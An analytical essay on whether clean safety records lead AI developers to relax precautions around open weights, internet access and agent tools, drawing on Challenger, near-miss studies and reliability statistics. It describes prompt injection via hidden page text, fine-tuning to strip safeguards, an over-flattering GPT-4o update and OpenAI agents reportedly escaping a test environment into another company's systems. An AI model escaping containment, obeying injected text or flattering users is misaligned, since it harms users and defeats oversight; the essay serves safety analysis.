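# Deployment pressure and the erosion of safety caution: open-weight releases, internet access and tool use by AI systems

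## What does it mean for caution to erode, and which decisions are at issue?

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes realistic paragraphs of text, but published only a small version. Synced (2019) reported that the company feared people would misuse the larger versions, for instance to produce fake news stories. Over the following months OpenAI published larger versions one at a time. This is called a staged release, in which a developer releases a system in steps and leaves time between them to look for harm. OpenAI published the largest version in November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

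The same sequence (a precaution, a quiet period, the end of the precaution) comes up in three kinds of decision about AI systems: whether to publish a model so that anyone can have a copy, whether to connect it to the internet, and whether to let it run commands on a computer. One worry is that a good record makes developers careless. But they may have learned sensibly from experience, or they may have wanted useful products and knowingly accepted the risk. *Erosion of caution* means dropping or loosening a precaution without new evidence that the danger it guarded against is smaller. Whether GPT-2 counts depends on what OpenAI found out in those nine months, which is less clear than it seems.

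### Weights

A language model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and they determine what the model produces for a given input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access that developers can give to a model. At one end, nobody outside the company can use it. In the middle, people use it through an app or their own software, while it runs on computers the company controls. At the other end, the model is open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and modify its weights. People often call such models "open source", though most of their developers withhold the training code and data.

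A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, and can add filters that check its inputs and outputs. Someone who has the weights can run the model without the filters and remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The safeguards still help protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Open weights also let people adapt a model to a minority language, keep sensitive data on their own machines, or look for flaws that the developer missed.

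### Tools, agents and the precautions around them

A model on its own only produces text. Tool use is its ability to call other software, such as a search engine, a browser or a program that runs code. The model writes a request in an agreed format, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model continues writing with that result available.

A model with a browser can read pages that its developer has never seen. It also sends data out, because fetching a page means sending a request to someone else's server, and the web address can contain a password or part of a private document. Command-line access goes further by letting a model run commands on a computer, so it can read, change or delete files and start programs. Gradient Flow's *The biggest AI risks sit outside the model* argues that a mediocre model with broad power to change things can be more dangerous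 than a stronger one with tightly restricted permissions.

An agent is a model that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps, with little human input between them. If a program crashes, a chatbot asked about it suggests a repair, while an agent opens the files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the important difference from earlier generative models is that agents can act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. A person can read a chatbot's bad advice and ignore it, but an agent's bad command may run before anyone sees it.

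Sandboxes and permission prompts are two common precautions for AI agents. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. A permission prompt asks a person to approve an agent's action before the agent carries it out. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, launched with prompts as the default; Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a setting in which every file change and every command waits for approval. However, sandboxes need new configuration for each new capability, and people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

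Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a page, and somebody has hidden a line in it telling AI systems to email the user's files to a stranger. The agent may do it. Both the user's request and the hidden line reach the model as text, and *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that the technology has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. The centre thinks developers may never fully fix this weakness, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. The harm depends on the agent's permissions. An agent with no tools would just give the user a strange summary, but one with access to email and the user's files could send those files to the stranger.

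### The claim in four steps

The worry about good records comes down to a chain:

1. A limited deployment shows no serious harm.
2. The developer lowers its estimate of the risk.
3. The developer grants wider access.
4. The new access carries dangers that the earlier record could not reveal.

Step 4 makes the chain dangerous. If a million people chat for a year with a model that has no tools, it will delete nobody's files, whatever its tendencies, because it has no way to. That year is decent evidence about whether the model gives rude or misleading answers, but close to no evidence about whether it would delete files if it could. Developers also tend to release a more capable model around the time they widen access, so the good record may belong to a weaker system.

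Step 1 is also unreliable, because "no serious harm" usually means that nobody saw any. A year with no reported harm can still include near misses, which could have caused serious harm but by luck did not, and harm that nobody traced back to the model.

The chain can also repeat, starting from the wider access. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that each generation of systems that companies deploy without catastrophe expands the implicit safety baseline for the next. The title phrase comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to describe how a departure from a safety standard comes to seem normal because no disaster follows.

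Bengio and colleagues describe a similar process that requires no misjudgement. Developers of open-weight models often argue from marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with available systems and information. The total risk can become large over many releases even if each one adds an acceptable amount.

Caution erodes in this sense only if a good safety record influenced the decision to relax a precaution. A company may connect its model to the internet because customers want current news and a competitor already offers it, and it might have done the same after a bad year. In that case, the good record came before the decision but didn't cause it. A claim of erosion therefore needs some evidence that the developer relaxed because of the record, which is harder to show than that it relaxed afterward.

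### Erosion, learning and a knowing trade

Two other things look just like erosion from outside. In learning, the developer has new evidence that the risk is lower than it thought, and loosens the precaution to match. Some companies make this a policy, called iterative deployment, and release systems early and often to learn about the risks from real use. In a knowing trade, the developer thinks the danger is as great as before but accepts it for the sake of a benefit.

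Barkett and colleagues similarly distinguish drift, in which competent people sincerely come to believe that a practice is safe, from the "amoral calculator", who consciously weighs the pros and cons of breaking a safety norm and then breaks it. The label is a bit unfair to people who make deliberate tradeoffs in general. A developer who expects some misuse of an open-weight model and publishes it anyway for the sake of research and cheap access may be wrong, but weighing the misuse against those benefits is not amoral.

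One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would have changed the developer's mind. A developer that means to learn says what could change its plans, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. In August 2019, when a version half the size of the largest was already public, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that findings from a research partner or malicious use of the public version could alter the plan to publish the rest.

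The resulting evidence was mixed. In a survey, people rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, so the increase in size seemed to add little. But partners at the Middlebury Institute found that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI also conceded that it could not be aware of all threats, and that motivated people could build such a model themselves. This last point is an argument from marginal risk, and it would have been as valid on the first day as after nine months. On balance, the decision looks more like learning than an erosion of caution, though OpenAI learned little.

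It is harder to say whether caution eroded in a case from 2026. On August 14, Anthropic began replacing permission prompts in Claude Code, by default on several of its plans, with an automated check that allows or blocks an agent's actions. This appears to remove a precaution, since a person no longer approves each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with an experiment. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which is also a small erosion of caution, but among users.

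So Anthropic did have new evidence that the old precaution was much weaker than it looked. That evidence is limited because Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product, and because the testers were not working on their own code, where they might have taken more care. The company reports that business customers who adopted the new mode produce about 25% more finished code changes, and that agents can now run for hours unattended. More unattended work means more chances for something to go wrong, but on the experiment's figures, an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before more of them got through than under human review. Anthropic seems to have learned from the evidence while also accepting more chances for error in exchange for more output. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand.

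Most real decisions will be mixtures of this sort, and outsiders rarely see a company's private estimate of a risk. They can judge a decision more easily when the developer has written down its conditions beforehand. Many developers now publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, and anyone can compare a later decision with it.

### Taking access back

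A mistake about risk matters less if the developer notices it in time and can undo it. Open-weight releases, internet access and tool use differ a good deal in how reversible they are and how likely the developer is to notice a mistake in time.

| Access | Can anyone withdraw it? | Who can? | Would anyone notice harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | No; websites can take down their copies, but others remain | Nobody | Often not, since no one oversees the copies |
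| Internet connection | Yes, though whatever the model has sent out stays out | The developer, if it hosts the model; otherwise whoever runs it | If someone reads the logs, or a victim complains |
| Command-line access | Yes, though some commands have permanent effects | The user, the user's employer, or the maker of the agent | Usually for deleted files, less often for copied ones |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the first row with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own computers. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. The company could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the developer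 keeps some operational control at every level of access short of published weights. Takedowns by hosting sites deter casual users, but a determined person can find another copy, and the developer can't make anyone install a repaired version.

Published weights are also the hardest kind of release to monitor. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that after the download, the developer has no central point from which to observe use. The developer can only guess from altered versions that people post publicly, or from abuse of similar models that companies host themselves. A lack of observed misuse is therefore least informative for the kind of release that the developer can never take back. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns against mistaking the absence of catastrophic misuse of open-weight models for evidence of safety. That absence is probably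 some evidence, but weak, because so few people are in a position to see the misuse.

A developer can cut a hosted model's network connection in moments, but only if it knows there is a reason to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Gradient Flow, nobody appears to have noticed for days.

The effects of commands an AI system can run with command-line access range from trivial to permanent. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Withdrawing access afterwards prevents further commands but doesn't undo earlier ones. A backup may restore the deleted rows, but the leak can't be reversed.

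The three decisions are also linked, because a developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone who downloads them make the other two decisions for their own copy. They can connect it to the internet and give it a command line, with or without a sandbox or permission prompts.

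## Why would a good safety record lead a developer to take more risk?

Sociologists, psychologists and safety engineers have described several ways a run of good outcomes can lead an organisation to relax its precautions. Most of their evidence comes from spacecraft, ships and factories, so it can suggest what to look for at an AI company but can't establish what happened there. Competition can also lead an organisation to relax its precautions, even without a good safety record.

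### How NASA came to accept burnt seals

Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the breakup to a joint in the shuttle's booster rockets that had worried some engineers for more than eight years.

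Each booster was a stack of steel cases full of fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the cases, the second as a backup for the first, and a layer of putty shielded them from the hot gas. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings. But in a 1977 test the joint opened slightly under pressure, although the design required it to close. Thiokol's engineers thought this would cause no significant problem. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center disagreed, and in January 1978 they warned in a memo of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". They sent a second memo a year later, but investigators never found a reply.

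On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the primary O-rings. The shuttle landed safely, and nobody reported the damage at the top-level review before the next flight.

In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had opened. It reclassified the joint as having no backup, which meant a single failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew. NASA's rules required a backup, so NASA waived the requirement in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. The official who signed the waiver recalled that people in the programme had thought the boosters "probably one of the least worrisome things we had".

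Another flight came back with burnt O-rings in February 1984, and this time Thiokol presented a limit for damage that the designers had never expected to see. It had calculated that the gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. NASA approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

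In January 1985, inspectors found that soot had blown past the primary O-rings during the coldest launch so far, at 53°F. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". On a flight that April, one primary ring never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, but the backup ring held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold that applies until someone solves the problem or shows that it won't recur. He waived it for six consecutive flights before Challenger's last.

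Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that before each flight he asked whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". But the experience base grew with every flight that landed safely with burnt rings, so the standard loosened without anyone deciding to lower it.

On the evening of January 27, 1986, the forecast for Challenger's launch time was about 26°F. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature in their flight records. They had some evidence that cold mattered, since an O-ring in a bench test at 50°F had failed to spring back into contact within ten minutes. One NASA manager said he was appalled at the recommendation. People on the call pressed the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't.

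Thiokol's staff left the call to confer privately. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president who had presented the recommendation, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, Thiokol recommended launching. Lund testified to the Presidential Commission that his company had always had to show it was ready to fly, but this evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and it could not. Boisjoly described the same reversal.

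The burden of proof mattered so much because the evidence on cold was too thin to prove either that the seals would hold at 26°F or that they would fail. The usual rule required proof that a launch was safe, so this uncertainty would have kept the shuttle on the ground. Reversing the rule to require proof of danger allowed the launch.

The managers also misread the evidence they had. They compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had launched at a wide range of temperatures. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

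Complacency was only one cause of the Challenger disaster. The Presidential Commission found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the waivers or the engineers' continuing objections, and very probably would have stopped the launch if they had. The Commission also noted, with some surprise, that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the call. And NASA's record was good only in the sense that twenty-four flights had returned. The engineers who examined the O-rings after those flights had been finding damage for years.

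### From NASA to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues compare the Challenger disaster with the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They argue that four mechanisms from the research on such failures are now at work at AI companies.

The first reason is production pressure, which makes safety work look like delay. AI companies compete with each other, and the United States competes with China. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof in AI has already shifted as it did at NASA, so that people who urge caution must prove their case. Their support is weak. The works they cite include a mathematical model of an AI race and a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and neither is based on observing how today's companies make decisions.

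Their second mechanism is false assurance from prior success, or treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. An uneventful record is sometimes real evidence, depending on what it covers, so they go too far in calling the inference logically invalid. They argue more convincingly that when a model passes its safety tests and then causes no visible trouble, the company tends to conclude that both the model and the tests are good. But the same quiet period could easily follow tests that missed a rare or hidden danger.

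Structural secrecy means that the ordinary division of labour keeps safety information from the people who make decisions, even when no one is trying to hide it. That is roughly what happened to the senior officials at NASA. At an AI company, a red team (people who attack a model to find its flaws) may report a problem but have no authority to delay the release. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who left AI companies and complained publicly that products came first. These accounts are first-hand, but people who leave in protest are not a random sample of the staff.

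The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. At Boeing, the company's own employees did much of the certification work that the Federal Aviation Administration nominally oversaw. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and decide whether they have complied. Outsiders struggle to check these companies because people mostly learn to evaluate the most advanced systems by building them.

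Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that this proves little. They offer an analogy and no "smoking gun", and write that "consistency is not proof". The departures and repeated revisions of safety policies could reflect eroding standards or companies learning as they go. They suggest that the direction and timing of policy revisions might eventually help distinguish between these explanations.

They also chose their three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Such cases can show how drift works, but measuring how often it ends in disaster would also require counting the organisations that relaxed a rule and had no accident. A review they cite found similar dynamics across thirty-three studies of industries such as oil, aviation and healthcare, which suggests that the pattern is common but doesn't show how often it leads to an accident.

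AI companies are better placed than NASA was in some ways and worse placed in others. They employ many people whose job is to worry about these dangers, and Barkett and colleagues concede that NASA was less self-aware at a comparable stage. But NASA's engineers could measure a burnt ring to a thousandth of an inch, while people who work on AI often can't agree whether odd behaviour is a warning or normal for the system. The AI industry is also young and, unlike NASA, has few written rules to depart from, so whatever companies happen to do can become the standard.

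Barkett and colleagues recommend that a developer should need positive evidence of safety before moving to the next stage of a staged release. OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-2. It planned to publish the model, and anyone who wanted to stop had to make the case for stopping. That was fairly harmless when the danger was fake news stories from a 2019 model, but the same default would be much harder to defend for a system that could break into other people's computers.

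*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applies Vaughan's idea to AI agents. Companies let language models take consequential actions even though the models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker has planted text for them to read (prompt injection). This usually goes well, and according to Rehberger the companies then become less cautious or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". He thinks they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had long wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious and well-publicised losses.

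Rehberger describes what he observes in the industry, and the passage doesn't count companies or decisions. But a record without incidents has a weakness with prompt injection that it didn't have with O-rings, because attackers choose when to attack. They have little reason to target an agent that can't reach anything valuable. If a company gives the agent access to bank accounts because nobody attacked it last year, it also gives attackers a reason to target it.

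### Near misses that look like successes

NASA's managers saw partly burnt seals and concluded that the seals worked. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have studied this kind of reasoning in experiments. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from near misses, because they count near misses as successes.

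In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data about failures. One group also read a final paragraph about a near miss. The design separates the effect of reading about a near miss from the effect of knowing the failure data.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, extended the work to natural and man-made disasters, using situations such as an approaching hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. They left out last-minute heroic rescues, which don't depend on chance. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, highlighted their main result, that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions.

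Suppose engineers know a storm of a certain strength has a one in ten chance of wrecking an oil rig. Such a storm arrives, and the rig survives because the largest wave happens to miss it. The chance next time is still one in ten. The crew may feel safer, but they have learned nothing new about the rig. In real cases nobody knows the true odds, so survival can be some evidence that the odds are good.

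A near miss can make people complacent or prompt them to act, and Tinsley and colleagues set out to explain when each happens. If an agent tries to email a customer list to a stranger and fails only because the address has a typo, the company could record that no data leaked and move on. Or it could record that its agent tried to leak the data and that none of its safeguards would have stopped the email. The second description gives the company a reason to restrict the agent.

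These experiments show how individuals respond to situations described to them. In a company, colleagues, lawyers and review meetings might correct the error or reinforce it. A near miss can also make people overconfident in this way only if someone notices it.

### Drifting without a decision

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how an organization can take more risk without anyone drawing a conclusion from its safety record. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher who began with control systems for hazardous industrial plants, pictured everyday work as moving around inside a space with three boundaries. The company fails financially beyond the first, the workload is intolerable beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third.

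Managers cut costs to keep the work away from financial failure, and workers find easier ways to do things to keep it away from overload. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the third boundary. People are always trying small variations in how they work, which gives them many chances to discover what saves money or effort. A safety campaign can push back, but in Rasmussen's view it works only while someone keeps it up.

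People often don't notice the movement because a well-designed system has several layers of protection, so if someone breaks one, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people dealt with cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking, and each tried to run their own part efficiently. Excess load made the ship less stable, while time pressure and changes in docking procedure added other dangers. None of them could easily see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen thought that if one event didn't trigger an accident of this kind, another eventually would.

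The same could happen with an AI agent that has both permission prompts and a sandbox. A programmer turns off the prompts because they are tedious, and nothing bad happens because the sandbox contains the agent's mistakes. A colleague on another team, assuming that a person still approves each command, opens the sandbox to the internet so that a tool will work. Each change is reasonable given what the person making it knows, but together they remove both protections without anyone having decided to do so.

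In this account, a good safety record leads to more risk simply because it gives nobody a reason to stop. The pressure to save money and effort keeps moving the work closer to the limit of what is safe. An accident might have made developers pull back, but that pressure continues while nothing visibly goes wrong.

Rasmussen supports his argument with court reports on Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and the chemical plant disasters at Bhopal and Flixborough. He has the same selection problem as Barkett and colleagues, because a firm that drifted towards the boundary and stopped in time leaves no court report. Drift is also easy to see after an accident, when investigators know which small changes mattered.

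He argued that working close to the boundary may be safer than relying on a wide margin that shrinks unpredictably, provided people know where the boundary is and can practise recovering from mistakes. This is a decent argument for loosening a precaution after measuring its effect, but developers would need to know where the boundary is, which is difficult with a new kind of access.

### Safeguards that invite more risk

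People sometimes respond to a new precaution by taking more risk, which offsets some of the added safety. This is called risk compensation. For example, a ship's captain with radar may sail faster through fog. In the best-known claim of this kind, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had offset the benefits of compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully. Other researchers have disputed his evidence, and it is much more plausible that drivers offset a little of the benefit than all of it.

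In his work on industrial systems, Rasmussen similarly found that people often adapted to safety improvements in ways the designers had not predicted. He thought that if a safeguard widens the margin for error, people will very likely work closer to the limit. The result then depends on how well the system recovers from mistakes. If the improvement also makes the loss of control more sudden, people can end up less safe than before.

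A safeguard that stops nine out of ten dangerous actions by AI agents reduces the expected harm tenfold if nothing else changes. If the developer responds by letting agents attempt ten times as many such actions, the expected harm returns to its original level. If the developer also gives them access to more important systems, the harm is greater than before. And if people stop watching because they trust the safeguard, the mistakes that get through will take longer to find.

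The same reasoning applies to choosing which system to build. Better safety methods make a powerful, risky system more attractive because the developer can get more benefit for the same danger. The developer might rationally accept a higher total risk in exchange for the added benefit. Drivers who speed up because they have better brakes get home sooner, and a company that gives a well-guarded agent more to do gets more work out of it. So risk compensation can be a deliberate tradeoff. It becomes a mistake when people overestimate how much the safeguard helps, which a record with few incidents can encourage them to do.

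### Competition, with or without a record

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a mathematical model in which competitors cut safety although they know exactly how dangerous it is. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
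- *s* is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- µ (the Greek letter mu) is the importance of capability. When µ is small, the teams are close in ability, and cutting safety is an effective way to get ahead.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

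Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower the score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

In the simplest version nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose every team has chosen the same *s*, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, because the winner succeeds with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by *e*. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. No team wants to change its choice when the gain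 equals the cost, which gives

*s* = µ / (*en*)

or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. Taking µ = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 3/5 |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster is a half with two bitter rivals and four fifths with five. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger. The researchers were surprised to find that information can increase the risk. If the two bitter rivals each learn their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, and it is also two thirds if both know everything about each other. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind.

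The teams in the model knowingly trade safety for a better chance of winning, because a more careful team would probably lose to a less careful one. They have not persuaded themselves that the danger is small, and none of the model's five quantities is a safety record. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that safety could decline gradually, as each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others.

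The exact figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because in the model there is a single race with a single winner, and precautions always slow a team down. Real companies have reasons for caution that the teams in the model don't. They release products repeatedly, a company whose product deletes customers' files will lose some of those customers, and regulators may step in. But the basic incentive is realistic. A company can believe that everyone should be slower and more careful, and still think it would be a mistake to be careful alone.

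A good record can also help a company justify risks it takes to keep up with a rival. The company needs a reason to give its staff and the public, and a year without incidents is a convenient one. It may then cite the record in every announcement even though the record did not affect its decision.

### What evidence each process would leave

These processes can all end in the same decision, such as giving an agent fewer restrictions, but they should leave different evidence behind.

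| Process | Does it need a good record? | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | Yes, at least the absence of disaster | Limits that move after someone exceeds them; approvals that cite earlier uneventful releases; objectors who have to prove danger |
| Near misses read as successes | Yes, with lucky escapes in it | Incident reports that stress the lack of harm, followed by the same access or more |
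| Drift under cost and workload | Only that nothing forces a correction | Daily practice that departs from written rules, with no recorded decision to change them |
| Risk compensation | No, though a good record can build trust in a safeguard | A new safeguard and wider access that arrive together, with the first as the reason for the second |
| Competition | No | Precautions that loosen soon after a rival's release, whatever the developer's own record |

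Some of this evidence is in meeting notes and internal messages that outsiders see only after a leak, a lawsuit or an official inquiry. Without the Presidential Commission, few people would have known that Mulloy had waived his own launch constraint six times. Public statements are easier to find but less reliable, since a company that loosened a precaution to catch up with a rival would probably rather talk about its safety record. The dates of failures and releases are harder to misrepresent. If a developer widens access shortly after its own serious failure, a good record can't be the explanation, and it becomes much more likely that the developer was responding to competition or knowingly accepting more risk in exchange for some benefit.

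## When does a record without accidents justify taking more risk?

In simple cases, statisticians can calculate how much a clean record proves. Suppose a system has completed *n* trials without a failure, every trial had the same chance *p* of failing, and no trial affected another. The chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any *p* that would have made the run less than 5% likely. The largest remaining *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

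If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and it takes about 3 million such trials to show that the rate is below one in a million. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that no patient had died in their series of operations. A surgeon with 50 operations and no deaths can rule out only death rates above about 6%.

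The true rate may be much lower than 3/*n*, and relying on such upper bounds can also lead to bad decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several of these bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all available knowledge of the risk, even if the resulting estimate looks less cautious. A hospital that required 3,000 accident-free cases before adopting any new operation would reject some operations that were safer than the ones it already performed.

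Whether the upper bound on the failure rate is low enough depends partly on how much people will use the system. If a developer tests an agent in 1,000 sessions, sees no failures, and releases it to customers who run a million sessions a day, the test is consistent with anywhere from zero to 3,000 failures a day.

### Software that has not failed yet

Software doesn't wear out. It fails when an unusual combination of events exposes a mistake in its design, so it can run well for years with the mistake in place. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much confidence a failure-free test can give. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant average rate and that the observer has no prior opinion of the program. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours is

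*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and one chance in eleven of lasting another 10,000.

Regulators wanted critical aircraft systems to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By this formula, an observer would need to watch a program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years on one machine, to have even odds that it would run without failure for another billion. The requirement is reasonable because it still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

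An observer who already trusts the program can claim more, but the extra confidence comes mostly from that earlier trust. Suppose a program must have even odds of running for a million hours without failing, and there is time to test it for only a thousand. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the observer essentially has to believe the program meets that requirement before the test begins.

A developer's history with earlier products is also limited evidence that its next one will be safe. If all *n* of its products have met their safety requirements, and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After nine successes, the tenth product still has a one in eleven chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic, because a new product is rarely as similar to the old ones as the formula assumes.

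Finding and fixing faults makes software more reliable, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In tests of one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a record without failures only partly applies once the software has changed. This is a problem for AI companies, which replace their models every few months.

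AI companies can accumulate hours of use faster than aircraft makers because millions of people use their products. But more hours solve only part of the problem. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* – 20 years on (2011), Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test itself had become more important. For instance, the program that decides whether each result counts as a failure might be wrong. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

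### How a long record can mislead

The 3/*n* rule counts independent trials, and a thousand sessions may amount to far fewer. Suppose an agent's mistakes depend mainly on how each customer has set up its computers, and 1,000 clean sessions come from ten customers. For predicting what will happen with an eleventh customer, the developer has closer to ten trials than 1,000. Ten clean trials leave room for a failure rate of about 26%. (The 3/*n* shortcut overstates the ceiling slightly for numbers this small.)

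Safeguards may also fail together. If two filters each miss 1% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are unrelated, one dangerous command in 10,000 gets past both. If they miss the same commands, one in 100 does. Littlewood and Strigini discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program so that one version could correct for another's errors. This improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that a model with the skills to get around one of an AI company's layers of protection can probably get around most of the others.

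The ceiling on the failure rate is also higher when monitoring misses some failures. If monitoring catches a fraction *d* of failures, then *n* trials with no detected failure give a ceiling of 3/(*nd*). After 1,000 such trials, the failure rate could be as high as 3% if monitoring catches one failure in ten, compared with 0.3% if it catches them all.

A record without accidents doesn't cover failures that only new access makes possible. For example, the record of a chatbot that had no way to delete files doesn't show whether it would delete the wrong ones if it could. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar limit for ordinary software. A program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and when they wrote, nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its failure rate in another.

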